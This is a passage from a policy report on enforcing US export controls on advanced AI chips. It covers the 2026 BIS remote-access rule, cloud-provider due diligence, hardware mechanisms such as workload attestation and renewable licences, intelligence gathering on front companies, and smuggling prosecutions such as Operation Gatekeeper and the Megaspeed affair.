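Renting was legal because BIS treated computing power as a service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to January 2009, when BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. BIS repeated the advice in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore rent an H100 to a customer in Shenzhen even though it could not send the chip there.

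No general rule required a licence for renting chips remotely until 19 November 2026, although politicians often describe the practice as cheating. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott grouped "remote access workarounds" with smuggling (transcript in Hendrix). Half of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with renting, and the other half requires licences for chips going to five countries.

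The rule attaches a condition to the chip but still doesn't treat renting as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip abroad if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

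Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the index that BIS also uses to decide which chips China may buy. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer B200s. At $30,000 each, 760 H100s would cost around $23 million.

Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur orders 5,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 2,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Those 2,000 come to nearly 32 million units, so a seller who knows about the agreement needs a licence. If the Shenzhen company rents only 700, the total is about 11 million and this part of the rule doesn't apply.

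If the operator first rents the chips to a Japanese company and replaces that customer with the Shenzhen one a year later, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. A data centre that already served such customers when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which could leave a cloud company with no new chips to rent out. Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal.

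Operators may try to stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. BIS accounts for this by counting "linked data centers", which share resources and work as one system, together. Unconnected providers are harder to deal with. A Shenzhen company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers that know nothing about one another. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could run copies of a finished model at all ten sites without much trouble.

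The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these don't pose the same threat. The exemption makes commercial sense but is difficult to police, because a company could rent the same 2,000 chips to recommend videos in March and train a language model in April. The operator would need a licence only for April, even though the customer and the chips' location would be the same in both months.

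### How cloud providers can check their customers

BIS puts much of the work of enforcing the rule on companies. Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Under US export rules, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts.

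A serious check would trace the customer's ownership from its registered owners up to the people behind them. The provider would ask where the money came from and whether the order made sense for the business. Megaspeed's sale through a British Virgin Islands company to a new shell would warrant more questions, as would its $5.7 million in cash against billions of dollars of orders. The provider should also ask who will use the chips, because its customer may rent them to someone else. The rule covers indirect access, so putting a front tenant between a data centre and Alibaba wouldn't make the arrangement legal.

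The provider must keep checking after the contract begins. It can see who pays the bills, who asks for technical help and when the chips are busy. It can also see the internet addresses people log in from, but these are weak evidence because a VPN can easily make a user in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

These checks cost less than inspecting a building, and providers already have most of the information. But providers have an incentive not to ask too many questions, because they may lose a customer to a provider that asks fewer. At $2 an hour for each chip, a customer that rents 5,000 chips all year is worth about $88 million. Nvidia's review of Megaspeed is a warning, because Nvidia saw no red flags despite being much larger and having far more compliance staff than most cloud providers.

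BIS has no obvious way to notice a breach. It will learn about the providers that apply for licences, but those are the ones trying to comply. For the others, it may have to wait for a rival, a former employee or an intelligence agency to report that a tenant is a front. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and every chip would pass its location check. An auditor could compare a provider's contracts and payments with the number of chips in use, which might reveal a hidden customer, but this would not catch a front tenant with convincing papers.

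Remote access may be harder to detect than smuggling, though it is easier to stop once found. A smuggler has to keep many chips hidden for years, whereas a front company renting chips remotely needs only a believable name, a bank account and a provider that prefers not to ask questions.

### Chips that report their workload

Supporters of hardware checks reply that a chip could report more than its location. Workload attestation would add signed information about what the chip has been computing, and the designers of the attestation system could choose how much detail to include.

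The least intrusive version would report only size. Each chip would count its operations and sign the total, and the provider or BIS would add up the totals for each customer. The sum for a group of identical chips is:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

A customer with 760 H100s would be just over the rule's threshold. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the customer's chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Researchers estimate the operations needed to train a language model as six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. By that estimate, the customer could train a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in those 90 days.

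A signed total of operations could show that a customer had stayed below a limit, or that an operator had understated how much computing power it sold. It would not show what the operations were for, since serving a popular chatbot for three months could use as many as training a new one.

A more detailed attestation would report the type of work a chip is doing. When chips train a large model, they usually run at a steady high load and exchange a lot of data at regular intervals. When they answer users' questions, the load rises and falls with demand, and separate groups of servers can work independently. Older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and products. A program could learn to classify workloads from these patterns, which might help BIS police the recommender exemption.

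It would also make mistakes, especially if a customer slowed down a training run or mixed in other work to disguise it. This would waste some computing power, but a company with no legal way to get chips might accept the loss. Even undisguised workloads are becoming harder to tell apart, because some newer recommender systems use the transformer, the same basic design as language models.

The most detailed approach would check the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and an inspector could later choose a few stretches to repeat and check the results against the fingerprints. The developer could not invent a harmless training run afterwards unless its record led to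 the same fingerprints.

Operation counting is closest to practical use, because GPUs already have counters for measuring performance. But those counters were built for engineers who want accurate readings, and an owner who controls the server's software might alter the readings before anyone signs them. A reliable version would need the chip itself to protect and sign them. Workload classification and repeated training are still mainly research ideas. When training is repeated, two GPUs can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the inspector has to allow for small differences, and a cheat can try to exploit that allowance.

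Checks on how a chip is used would reveal more about lawful users than a location check does. Signed totals would show how much computing power a company uses, which its rivals would like to know. A report of the workload type could reveal that the company had begun training a new model. An inspector who repeated part of a training run would have access to the model and data, unless the work took place on a secure machine that released only the result. Many customers pay for Confidential Compute so that even the data centre's owner can't see their work, and they would be reluctant to let a foreign government see some of it.

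A more basic limit is that workload attestation doesn't identify the customer. If the American university and the Chinese military contractor each trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 760 chips, their signed workload reports might be identical, just as their chips' locations were. Attestation helps when the customer is known but the use is in doubt, as with a Chinese company that says it is running a recommender system. It doesn't help much if the customer is a front, because somebody still has to find out who is behind it.

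### Chips that need permission to keep running

Under a renewable licence, a chip reports very little but works only while it holds a valid permission. The chip's maker would store a public key inside it, and the licensing authority would keep the matching private key. The authority would use its key to sign a permission letting one named chip run for, say, 90 days or a fixed number of operations. The chip would check the signature and begin counting down. When the permission ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner installed a new permission.

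The chip wouldn't need a constant internet connection, because an employee could carry the permission into the building on a memory stick. Researchers therefore often call the method offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines it as one possible export-control tool.

A permission system can't reveal who is using a chip, but it makes late discoveries much more useful. Investigators may need two years to learn that a buyer is a front. By then the buyer has had two years of computing power, and can keep using the chips if they are ordinary ones. If the chips need a new permission every 90 days, the authority can refuse the next renewal, and they will stop working within three months wherever they are.

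BIS inspectors checking on Megaspeed saw sealed crates in late 2024, and Nvidia later decided that the company was hiding boxes. If the chips had needed renewed permission to keep running, BIS or Nvidia could have refused it until Megaspeed produced the missing 50,000 chips. Chips in a Malaysian warehouse could have started again after an inspection, while chips in China would have become useless. Neither BIS nor Nvidia would have had to prove in court that anyone had smuggled them.

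That power is also the main reason to object to the system. A cloud company in Malaysia would need an American authority's permission every 90 days for as long as it owned the chips. A software fault or a diplomatic quarrel could stop a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. The authority could reduce this risk by issuing longer permissions and giving warning before any chip stopped, but both would give smugglers more time. The authority's private key would also be a valuable target, because anyone who stole it could sign permanent permissions for every chip that accepted its signatures.

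Some of the technology already exists. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the buyer pays to activate them. But a smuggler with thousands of disabled $30,000 chips has a much stronger reason to attack the hardware than a customer who wants an extra feature. The countdown and the signature check would have to resist people with a laboratory and plenty of time, which probably requires new hardware. Most chips that customers already own would therefore not be covered.

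The system would not have to reveal much about lawful users. A renewal request could contain only the chip's identity and a random number, which would stop the owner from reusing an old permission. The authority would learn that someone still wanted to run the chip, but not for what purpose. In return for this privacy, customers would have to accept that someone else could turn their machines off.

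### Chips that stop when moved

A geographic lock combines a location check with a renewable licence. A landmark server near the approved site would send the chip a timed challenge, and if the reply came back fast enough, the authority would issue a short-term licence. If a chip approved for Singapore were in Shenzhen, its reply would arrive too late, so its licence would not be renewed and it would soon stop working.

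Under an ordinary location check, a smuggler can keep the chip off the network, and BIS won't know what happened to it. A locked chip stops working if it doesn't respond to the check. This could deter buyers in China from paying for smuggled chips at all, which reporting alone would not do.

The components of a geographic lock are more mature than the complete system. Nvidia's location software is already in use, but a lock would also need permissions that the chip enforces against its owner, and it would have to handle network failures and lawful moves between data centres. It would reveal the same rough location as a timed check. It would only stop smuggling, because a restricted company could still rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip moving. Of all the hardware proposals, the geographic lock does the least to answer CSIS's argument.

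### Programmable rules and easier export terms

The most ambitious proposal, which James Petrie and three colleagues set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would put several of these functions into one device. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would monitor how the owner used the chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could limit training, require permission, or check that a model had passed a safety test before it ran.

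The parties could update the design's rules after the sale, which is useful because export controls have changed nearly every year since 2022. For example, the remote-access threshold could become a rule inside the machine, and BIS could raise it later without replacing the hardware. The processor would report only whether the owner had followed the rule, so a lawful customer could prove compliance without revealing its model or data.

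Petrie and colleagues want the system to be open source, so that a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Beijing could check what it does. This addresses some of the worry about hidden backdoors, but customers would also care who could change the rules. If the US government could change them alone, customers would be subject to its decisions even if the system had no backdoor. Requiring every party to agree would prevent BIS from responding quickly to a new kind of evasion.

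Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device would be technically challenging to build. The design is for future chips, so it can't help with the hundreds of thousands that may already have reached the wrong users. It also has the same weakness as workload attestation, because a processor could enforce a limit on a Chinese customer only if someone had given it correct information about the customer's nationality.

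Chip makers have little reason to build any of this for customers who don't want it, but export terms could give them one. The RAND paper considers exempting chips with suitable protections from the 3A090 and 4A090 controls. BIS could start smaller. It already reviews remote-access licences case by case, so it could approve larger rentals for data centres whose chips sign their workload totals, and ask for frequent audits from everyone else.

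This would suit a Malaysian provider that openly rents chips to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations. The provider has named its customer and wants the licence. Only the workload is still in doubt, and BIS could check it with a signed report. A tenant acting as a front for another company would never apply. BIS should therefore write the terms so that security features can make up for uncertainty about the workload, but never about the owner. Otherwise a company like Megaspeed could get easier access to chips by buying the most secure ones.

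## Gathering intelligence on buyers and shipments

Finding out who is behind a front company takes evidence from outside the chip, such as company registers, shipping records, informants and private messages. Intelligence-driven enforcement means collecting this evidence continuously and using it to choose which buyers to investigate, instead of waiting until a violation is discovered.

### From a scrap of information to a case

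Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. Officials decide what they want to know, collectors gather information, analysts interpret it, and the answers lead officials to new questions. For chips, the first question might be which companies in Malaysia are buying servers for someone else.

Suppose trade data show that a two-month-old company in Kuala Lumpur has imported 250 AI servers. An analyst first has to identify the company, whose name may be spelled differently in English, Malay and Chinese records. The analyst then looks up its directors and checks whether its address has enough electricity to run the servers. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The company may be a new branch of an old one, or its building may be unfinished.

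After ruling out the innocent explanations, the analyst passes the lead to a BIS agent, who decides whether to open a case. The agent then needs evidence that a court will accept, such as the American seller's invoices and emails, and may have to prove from scratch what the analyst already believes.

Most leads depend on several weak signs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 buyers divert chips. Of the diverters, 60 per cent are less than a year old and half have bought more servers than their sites can power. Among honest buyers, the figures are 6 per cent and 5 per cent. Age alone would put about 60 honest companies under suspicion, and excess servers alone about 50. If the signs are independent, about three diverters and three honest companies show both. Investigating those six would catch three diverters and miss seven. In practice, more honest companies would probably show both signs, because new companies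 are also more likely to have unfinished buildings that can't yet power their servers.

BIS can draw on several kinds of information. The delays below are rough and vary a lot between cases.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | The stated buyer, quantity and use | Sales that need no licence, and lies | None, since they arrive before the sale |
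| Trade records | Who shipped what to whom | Mislabelled goods, and countries that keep records private | Weeks or months |
| Company registers | Owners, directors and shared addresses | People who lend their names to hidden owners | Days for one company, months for a network |
| Company disclosures | Orders, emails and compliance worries | Whatever the company never asked | Often months after the sale |
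| Tips | Plans and intentions | Schemes with no willing informant | Unpredictable |
| End-use checks | What is at a site that day | Later moves and remote users | Weeks to arrange |
| Classified collection | Private messages, payments and government ties | Buyers nobody has chosen to watch | Hours to years |

### Licences and public records

Licence applications are the easiest source of intelligence to obtain because exporters have to supply them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for five more countries. BIS should therefore learn the stated buyer's name before chips leave for those countries, and a smuggler will have to lie to the government as well as to the seller.

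Staff still have to review the licence applications. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that by April 2026, staff turnover of nearly 20 per cent and months-long reviews had cut the number of licences BIS processed by about a quarter. The rule has since added more work.

Researchers outside government have learned a lot from public records. They often start with a Chinese procurement notice that names a restricted chip and the company that won the contract. They look up that company's shareholders and managers, then search for other companies with the same people, address or phone number. Trade records may show that one of those companies imported servers, and from whom.

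WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) used this method to study Tsinghua University, one of China's leading AI research centres. It began with 54 procurement records from a seven-month period and added data on ownership, management links and shared identifiers. In a larger search for The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. Its trade analysis also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also shipped out similar hardware.

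The main advantage of these findings is that nothing in them is secret. BIS can show them to a bank, a foreign police force or a jury, and anyone who doubts them can look up the same records.

But the military procurement records in Costello's study show only that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, not that the chips arrived, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Agreements alone don't prove this irrefutably, although it would be surprising if none of them had led to a delivery.

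The method is also slow. C4ADS published its September 2026 findings eight months after the last government record it used. Buyers who know that foreigners read the notices can also stop naming the chips, which would make the notices less useful just as investigators come to rely on them.

### Companies and informants

Sellers have information that is not in any public record, such as who placed an order and how the buyer answered questions about it. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chip makers verify their products reach only authorised buyers, and that governments enforce stronger checks on intermediaries.

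After the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from "executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). The case supports their point about executives, but Super Micro's compliance staff had tried to hold the shipments. BIS would have learned more from those employees than from anyone outside the company, so it needs a way to hear from compliance staff directly.

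The government is relying more on punishment to make companies careful. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) says fines are rising while official training and outreach have slowed, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a Commerce Department that engages less with industry. Higher fines should encourage companies to report their own violations, because BIS is more lenient with companies that do. But a company can report only the violations it recognises, and a small distributor that has had no training may not recognise a front company.

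Rewards could bring in people who have no reason to come forward now. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would create a programme at BIS like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects because of their information. On a $100 million fine, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million, which could compensate an employee for the career they often risk by reporting their employer.

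Paying informants a share of the fine works best when the offender is a large company with money in the United States. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets that the US can seize, so its bookkeeper could give BIS conclusive evidence and earn nothing. BIS could instead offer a set sum for information that leads to diverted chips. Either reward would also attract false or mistaken tips, which someone would have to sort through.

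Chip checks could help BIS sort through tips. Suppose a warehouse worker reports that 500 servers left a site in Johor last Tuesday. BIS would have trouble confirming this from Washington, but if those servers stopped responding to a landmark on the same day, it would have good reason to believe the worker. The tip would also give BIS a reason to investigate those servers before any others that had stopped responding.

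### End-use checks and the people who make them

BIS makes some end-use checks before it grants a licence and others after delivery. An officer posted abroad, a visiting agent or an embassy staff member goes to the buyer's premises, asks about the business and looks for the goods. If BIS can't establish that the buyer is genuine, it can put the company on the Unverified List, which warns exporters and requires them to collect a signed statement from the company before each sale.

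BIS gathers intelligence on buyers and shipments with a small staff. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and raised that by about a fifth for 2026. As of early 2025, BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It has made somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from both parties to proposed cuts in BIS's funding.

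Those 1,000 checks have to cover everything BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. The chips BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026 would alone fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. If an officer in Singapore has no other duties and needs two working days for each visit, including travel and the report, they can make about 100 visits a year across the whole region.

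A host government can also refuse a visit. In China, BIS needs the Commerce Ministry's cooperation. Since October 2022, BIS policy has been to start the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. This penalizes the buyer for a refusal, but four months is plenty of time to move a few hundred servers. Tang and Tran call verifying the intended use of chips inside China "structurally very difficult" and note that the US has little leverage there once the chips have arrived.

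### Classified collection

Intelligence agencies can get information that inspectors and researchers cannot. They may be able to read messages between a front company and its real customer, trace a payment through several banks, or use satellites to watch a data centre being built. Such intelligence is the best hope of exposing a front tenant with convincing papers, because the tenant and the customer have to communicate and move money between them.

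The Megaspeed affair is a rare public example of such work. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI and Spy Scandal* (2026), an AFP timeline, cites a newspaper report that US intelligence officials concluded that a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed was passing information to Beijing. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), officials warned about the executive in a highly classified 2026 memo, which the government has not released.

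Even if that conclusion is right, it concerns a person's loyalties, not where any chips went, so a prosecutor would need other evidence to show that Megaspeed broke export law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reports that Commerce began to examine Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns. The affair therefore does not show that spies found the company first. The Justice Department, which now leads the criminal investigation, had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, about two years after Commerce started.

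Agencies also have to choose their targets. An analyst who spends a month on Megaspeed can't spend it on 20 small resellers, and an agency that hasn't been told to look for chip smuggling may never translate a message that reveals it.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have hidden trackers in some chip shipments. This method combines checks on the chip with intelligence about the buyer, because the trackers report a location but agents need intelligence to choose which shipments to track.

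Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, says BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes take part. Two people in the supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the outer boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. The large trackers may have been partly decoys, since a smuggler who finds one might stop looking. Dell said it was not aware of a government programme to put trackers in its products.

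A tracker in a shipment can lead investigators to the warehouse where someone changes the labels and to the company that books the next flight, and each stop may reveal another member of the network. A location check on the chip months later, once it is in Shenzhen, would reveal only the last member.

Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for them. In the ALX Solutions case, an affidavit quotes a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker on a batch of H200 servers. Searching takes smugglers some time, but if they find a tracker, the whole network learns that it is under investigation.

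The law limits when agents can use trackers. *Reason* magazine says that tracking a company's shipment requires either a warrant or the company's consent, citing *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a suspect's car. A source told Reuters that agents sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval. Both accounts may be partly right, because the government has wider powers to search goods that are leaving the country. The source added that a warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial.

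US customs agents hid a tracker in a crate from Hughes Aircraft as early as 1985, so the method is well established. Reuters could not find out how often agents have used it for chips. Tracking probably can't cover much of the trade, because agents need physical access to each shipment, and few will have it when a server goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Intelligence officers inside BIS

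In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), former US intelligence officer Christian Chung argues that BIS receives intelligence too irregularly, through one-off reports, emails and calls. BIS has an Information Triage Unit that reviews intelligence about foreign buyers, but he says the unit is short of resources and underused. Other agencies lend staff to investigations of particular companies, then take them back when the case ends.

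Chung wants to make the arrangement permanent. About ten people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Treasury's financial intelligence office would work beside BIS's enforcement staff. They would map smuggling routes and shell companies every day, whether or not BIS had opened a case. BIS lacks secure offices and classified computers, so the Director of National Intelligence would lend it some. The group could work within the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which now mainly keeps agencies from interfering with one another's cases.

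Chung calls the approach "monitor, verify, and prevent". Suppose the group learns that a newly registered company in Penang shares a paymaster with a known front company. At present, BIS might hear about this after the company has bought its servers. Under his plan, analysts would tell the licensing staff at once, and BIS could put the company on the Unverified List before its first large order. The group would also declassify some of what it learned, such as the naming patterns of front companies, so sellers could watch for them. Its members would play the part of Chinese buyers to find weaknesses in new rules before BIS issued them.

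Chung also sees a use for technical checks. He writes that privacy-preserving tools for verifying where chips are could give such a group continuous assurance and spare companies intrusive audits. Similarly, the experts Tang and Tran consulted valued location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate. The choice between hardware and intelligence is therefore less stark than CSIS's slogan suggests, at least for people who have considered how investigators would work.

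Chung says agencies could arrange the plan among themselves without new laws or money. But the ten people would have to leave other work, and he acknowledges that the National Security Agency already struggles to find AI experts. He therefore wants the White House to make chip enforcement a formal intelligence priority, and Congress to support it with money and oversight through the yearly Intelligence Authorization Act.

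He also expects companies to worry that spies will read what they tell BIS, so he proposes keeping compliance reports separate from the work of the intelligence staff and having an inspector general check the separation. This would protect companies, but the group would be less useful if nobody could compare a seller's records with intelligence about its buyer. A better rule might let a few BIS employees with security clearances see both, while giving the intelligence agencies no access to the company files.

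### What the government has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that Commerce work with intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls worldwide, and that the government increase end-use monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS has no officer. It also recommended exploring the use of location verification on the chips. Chung complained that the plan did not explain how BIS and the intelligence agencies would work together.

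Outsiders can't easily tell how far the agencies have followed the plan, since much of the work would be secret. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that the US was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported on 3 December that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because their cases were stalling. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) says that dozens of investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026)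 reports that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false".

These are allegations, and the former officials may have grievances. If they are right, a shortage of intelligence was not the main problem in 2025. BIS already had dozens of suspected diversions to investigate, and ten analysts from other agencies would have added more. Reports of chips that had stopped responding would have gone to the same department and might have been handled the same way. The FBI's involvement offers some protection, because it is harder for one agency to bury a lead that another agency also has.

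Chung saw a milder form of this conflict in Commerce's duty to both promote and restrict American exports. He supported a "50% rule", which would automatically extend restrictions to companies mostly owned by listed firms. BIS adopted one within days of his article, then suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. Chung thought better intelligence would ease the conflict by letting BIS target fewer companies. That may help if officials are hesitant, but not if they have decided to put sales or diplomacy first.

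### Secrecy and the problem of proof

Intelligence that convinces an analyst can still be unusable in court. If the only proof that a Malaysian company is a front comes from an intercepted call, using the call at trial could reveal that the US can listen to that phone. American courts have procedures that let prosecutors substitute a summary for some secret evidence, but the agency that collected the evidence may still prefer losing the case to risking its source.

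Defenders of the approach reply that investigators can use secret intelligence to find evidence they can present in court. An intercepted call might lead an agent to the right invoice among thousands, and the jury would need to see only the invoice. BIS can also refuse a licence without a trial. Defenders can point to counterproliferation, where, Chung says, intelligence officers and police have worked together for many years under congressional oversight.

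Blocked visits and missing informants matter less if investigators have several sources of intelligence. If China refuses an end-use check, satellite images may still show whether the building has enough cooling for the servers it is supposed to hold. If nobody inside a network will talk, its bank transfers may still provide evidence. But a small, careful network that buys 50 servers and never repeats a company name could escape all of these methods, so agencies are much more likely to find another large buyer like Megaspeed.

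The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't judge how well intelligence about buyers works. Tee and Happel could report how often their fingerprints identified the right chip, but nobody can publish a similar figure for secret intelligence while the share of smugglers it detects is unknown. A run of successful cases might mean that the agencies are catching most smugglers, or just that smuggling is common.

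BIS could partly measure how much intelligence improves its end-use checks by choosing some of them at random. Suppose it made 800 visits based on intelligence and 200 to randomly chosen buyers of AI chips, and found serious problems at 80 of the first group (10 per cent) and 4 of the second (2 per cent). The visits based on intelligence would then be about five times as likely to find a serious problem. If the rates were the same, intelligence would not be improving the choice of sites. BIS could publish both rates without naming a source or a company. The random visits would also give a rough estimate of how common diversion is among known buyers, though not among buyers unknown to BIS.

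## Breaking up a diversion network

Once investigators identify a diversion network, they can stop its next shipment or keep watching. Stopping the shipment keeps those chips out of China but warns the smugglers. Watching may reveal more of the network, but more chips could get through.

### What "counterproliferation tools" are

CSIS wants the government to "expand counterproliferation tools" but doesn't define them. It calls for posting US officials with foreign governments, joint investigations and more staff at BIS. In nuclear and missile cases, the phrase usually means legal powers to intercept shipments, work undercover, prosecute people, and cut companies off from suppliers and banks. The US can already use most of these powers against chip smugglers, many of them under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

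| Tool | Main legal basis | Evidence needed | Usual speed | What it stops | How networks recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure in transit | ECRA and customs law | Suspicion to detain goods, probable cause to seize them | Hours or days | One shipment | New port, label or shipper |
| Undercover operation | ECRA | A lead and a way in | Weeks or months | One deal, and it can expose the buyer | Dealing only with trusted contacts |
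| Prosecution | ECRA, smuggling and money-laundering laws | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Years | People within reach of US courts | Replacing them |
| Temporary denial order | ECRA | Signs of an imminent violation | Days or weeks | A named party's trade in US-controlled goods | New company name |
| Entity List | ECRA and BIS rules | Specific facts giving reasonable cause | Weeks or months | Unlicensed supply to a named company | New company name |
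| Financial sanctions | Emergency powers law and an executive order | A written case, which may be partly secret | Months | Dollar payments, and use of assets in the US | Other names, banks or currencies |
| Bank reporting | Bank Secrecy Act | A bank's suspicion | About a month | Nothing directly, but it produces leads | Smaller payments, foreign banks |
| Civil penalty on a seller | ECRA | Proof of a violation, but not of intent | Often years | Careless selling | Less careful sellers |

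The speeds are rough and don't include the time it takes to find the network.

### Seizures and undercover work

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Texas, included a seizure that the smugglers worked around and an undercover operation that exposed more of them. According to The Wire China, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through his shell company, Hao Global. Epoch AI's list, which leaves out failed attempts, counts only 1,776 chips in this case.

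In late 2024 the first batch, 60 circuit boards holding up to eight chips each, travelled from North Carolina to Hong Kong through New York and Singapore. In February 2025 BIS agents detained the next shipment in Atlanta. Hsu switched to a group of warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with stickers for a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. The network then declared the boards as "adapters" and sent them to Canada. Investigators found that five shipments had gone to these warehouses, so the network had replaced its route within about three months.

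In early May somebody told agents about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent two days later. Agents then quietly removed the chips, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May a person linked to the Hong Kong buyer, Fortune Global, offered the undercover agent $1 million to get the chips back. A week later a team came to inspect the boards while investigators watched on camera. The buyer's side paid the ransom into a government account and sent three lorries, and BIS detained the goods again.

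The ruse led agents to Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company and allegedly organised the inspection. An ordinary seizure might have caught only the chips and the warehouse workers. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling. Both have pleaded not guilty. ECRA lets BIS work undercover without first proving a crime, although agents may not entrap someone who had no inclination to commit one.

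The agents depended on an informant. Location checks wouldn't have revealed the warehouse, because the chips were in boxes. The Chip Security Act wouldn't have required a check when Lenovo sold the chips, because the sale was within the United States.

### Prosecution

In a criminal case under ECRA, prosecutors have to show that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Smuggling carries up to 10 years.

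Private messages are often the best evidence of intent. The Department of Justice says agents in the ALX Solutions case searched the company's office and seized two defendants' phones, which contained messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade the controls. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages, now in the court record, in which Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly assured a partner that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

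A defendant who cooperates can lead prosecutors to other people. Hsu has agreed to help the authorities and could get a shorter sentence, Covering Katy News reports. Ting-Wei Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, under a plea agreement in the Super Micro case, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment in the Super Micro case that adds a new defendant, Shuwei Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant, but this is the first US criminal case to publicly link it to diversion. Sun's information may have helped, though the timing alone doesn't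 prove it.

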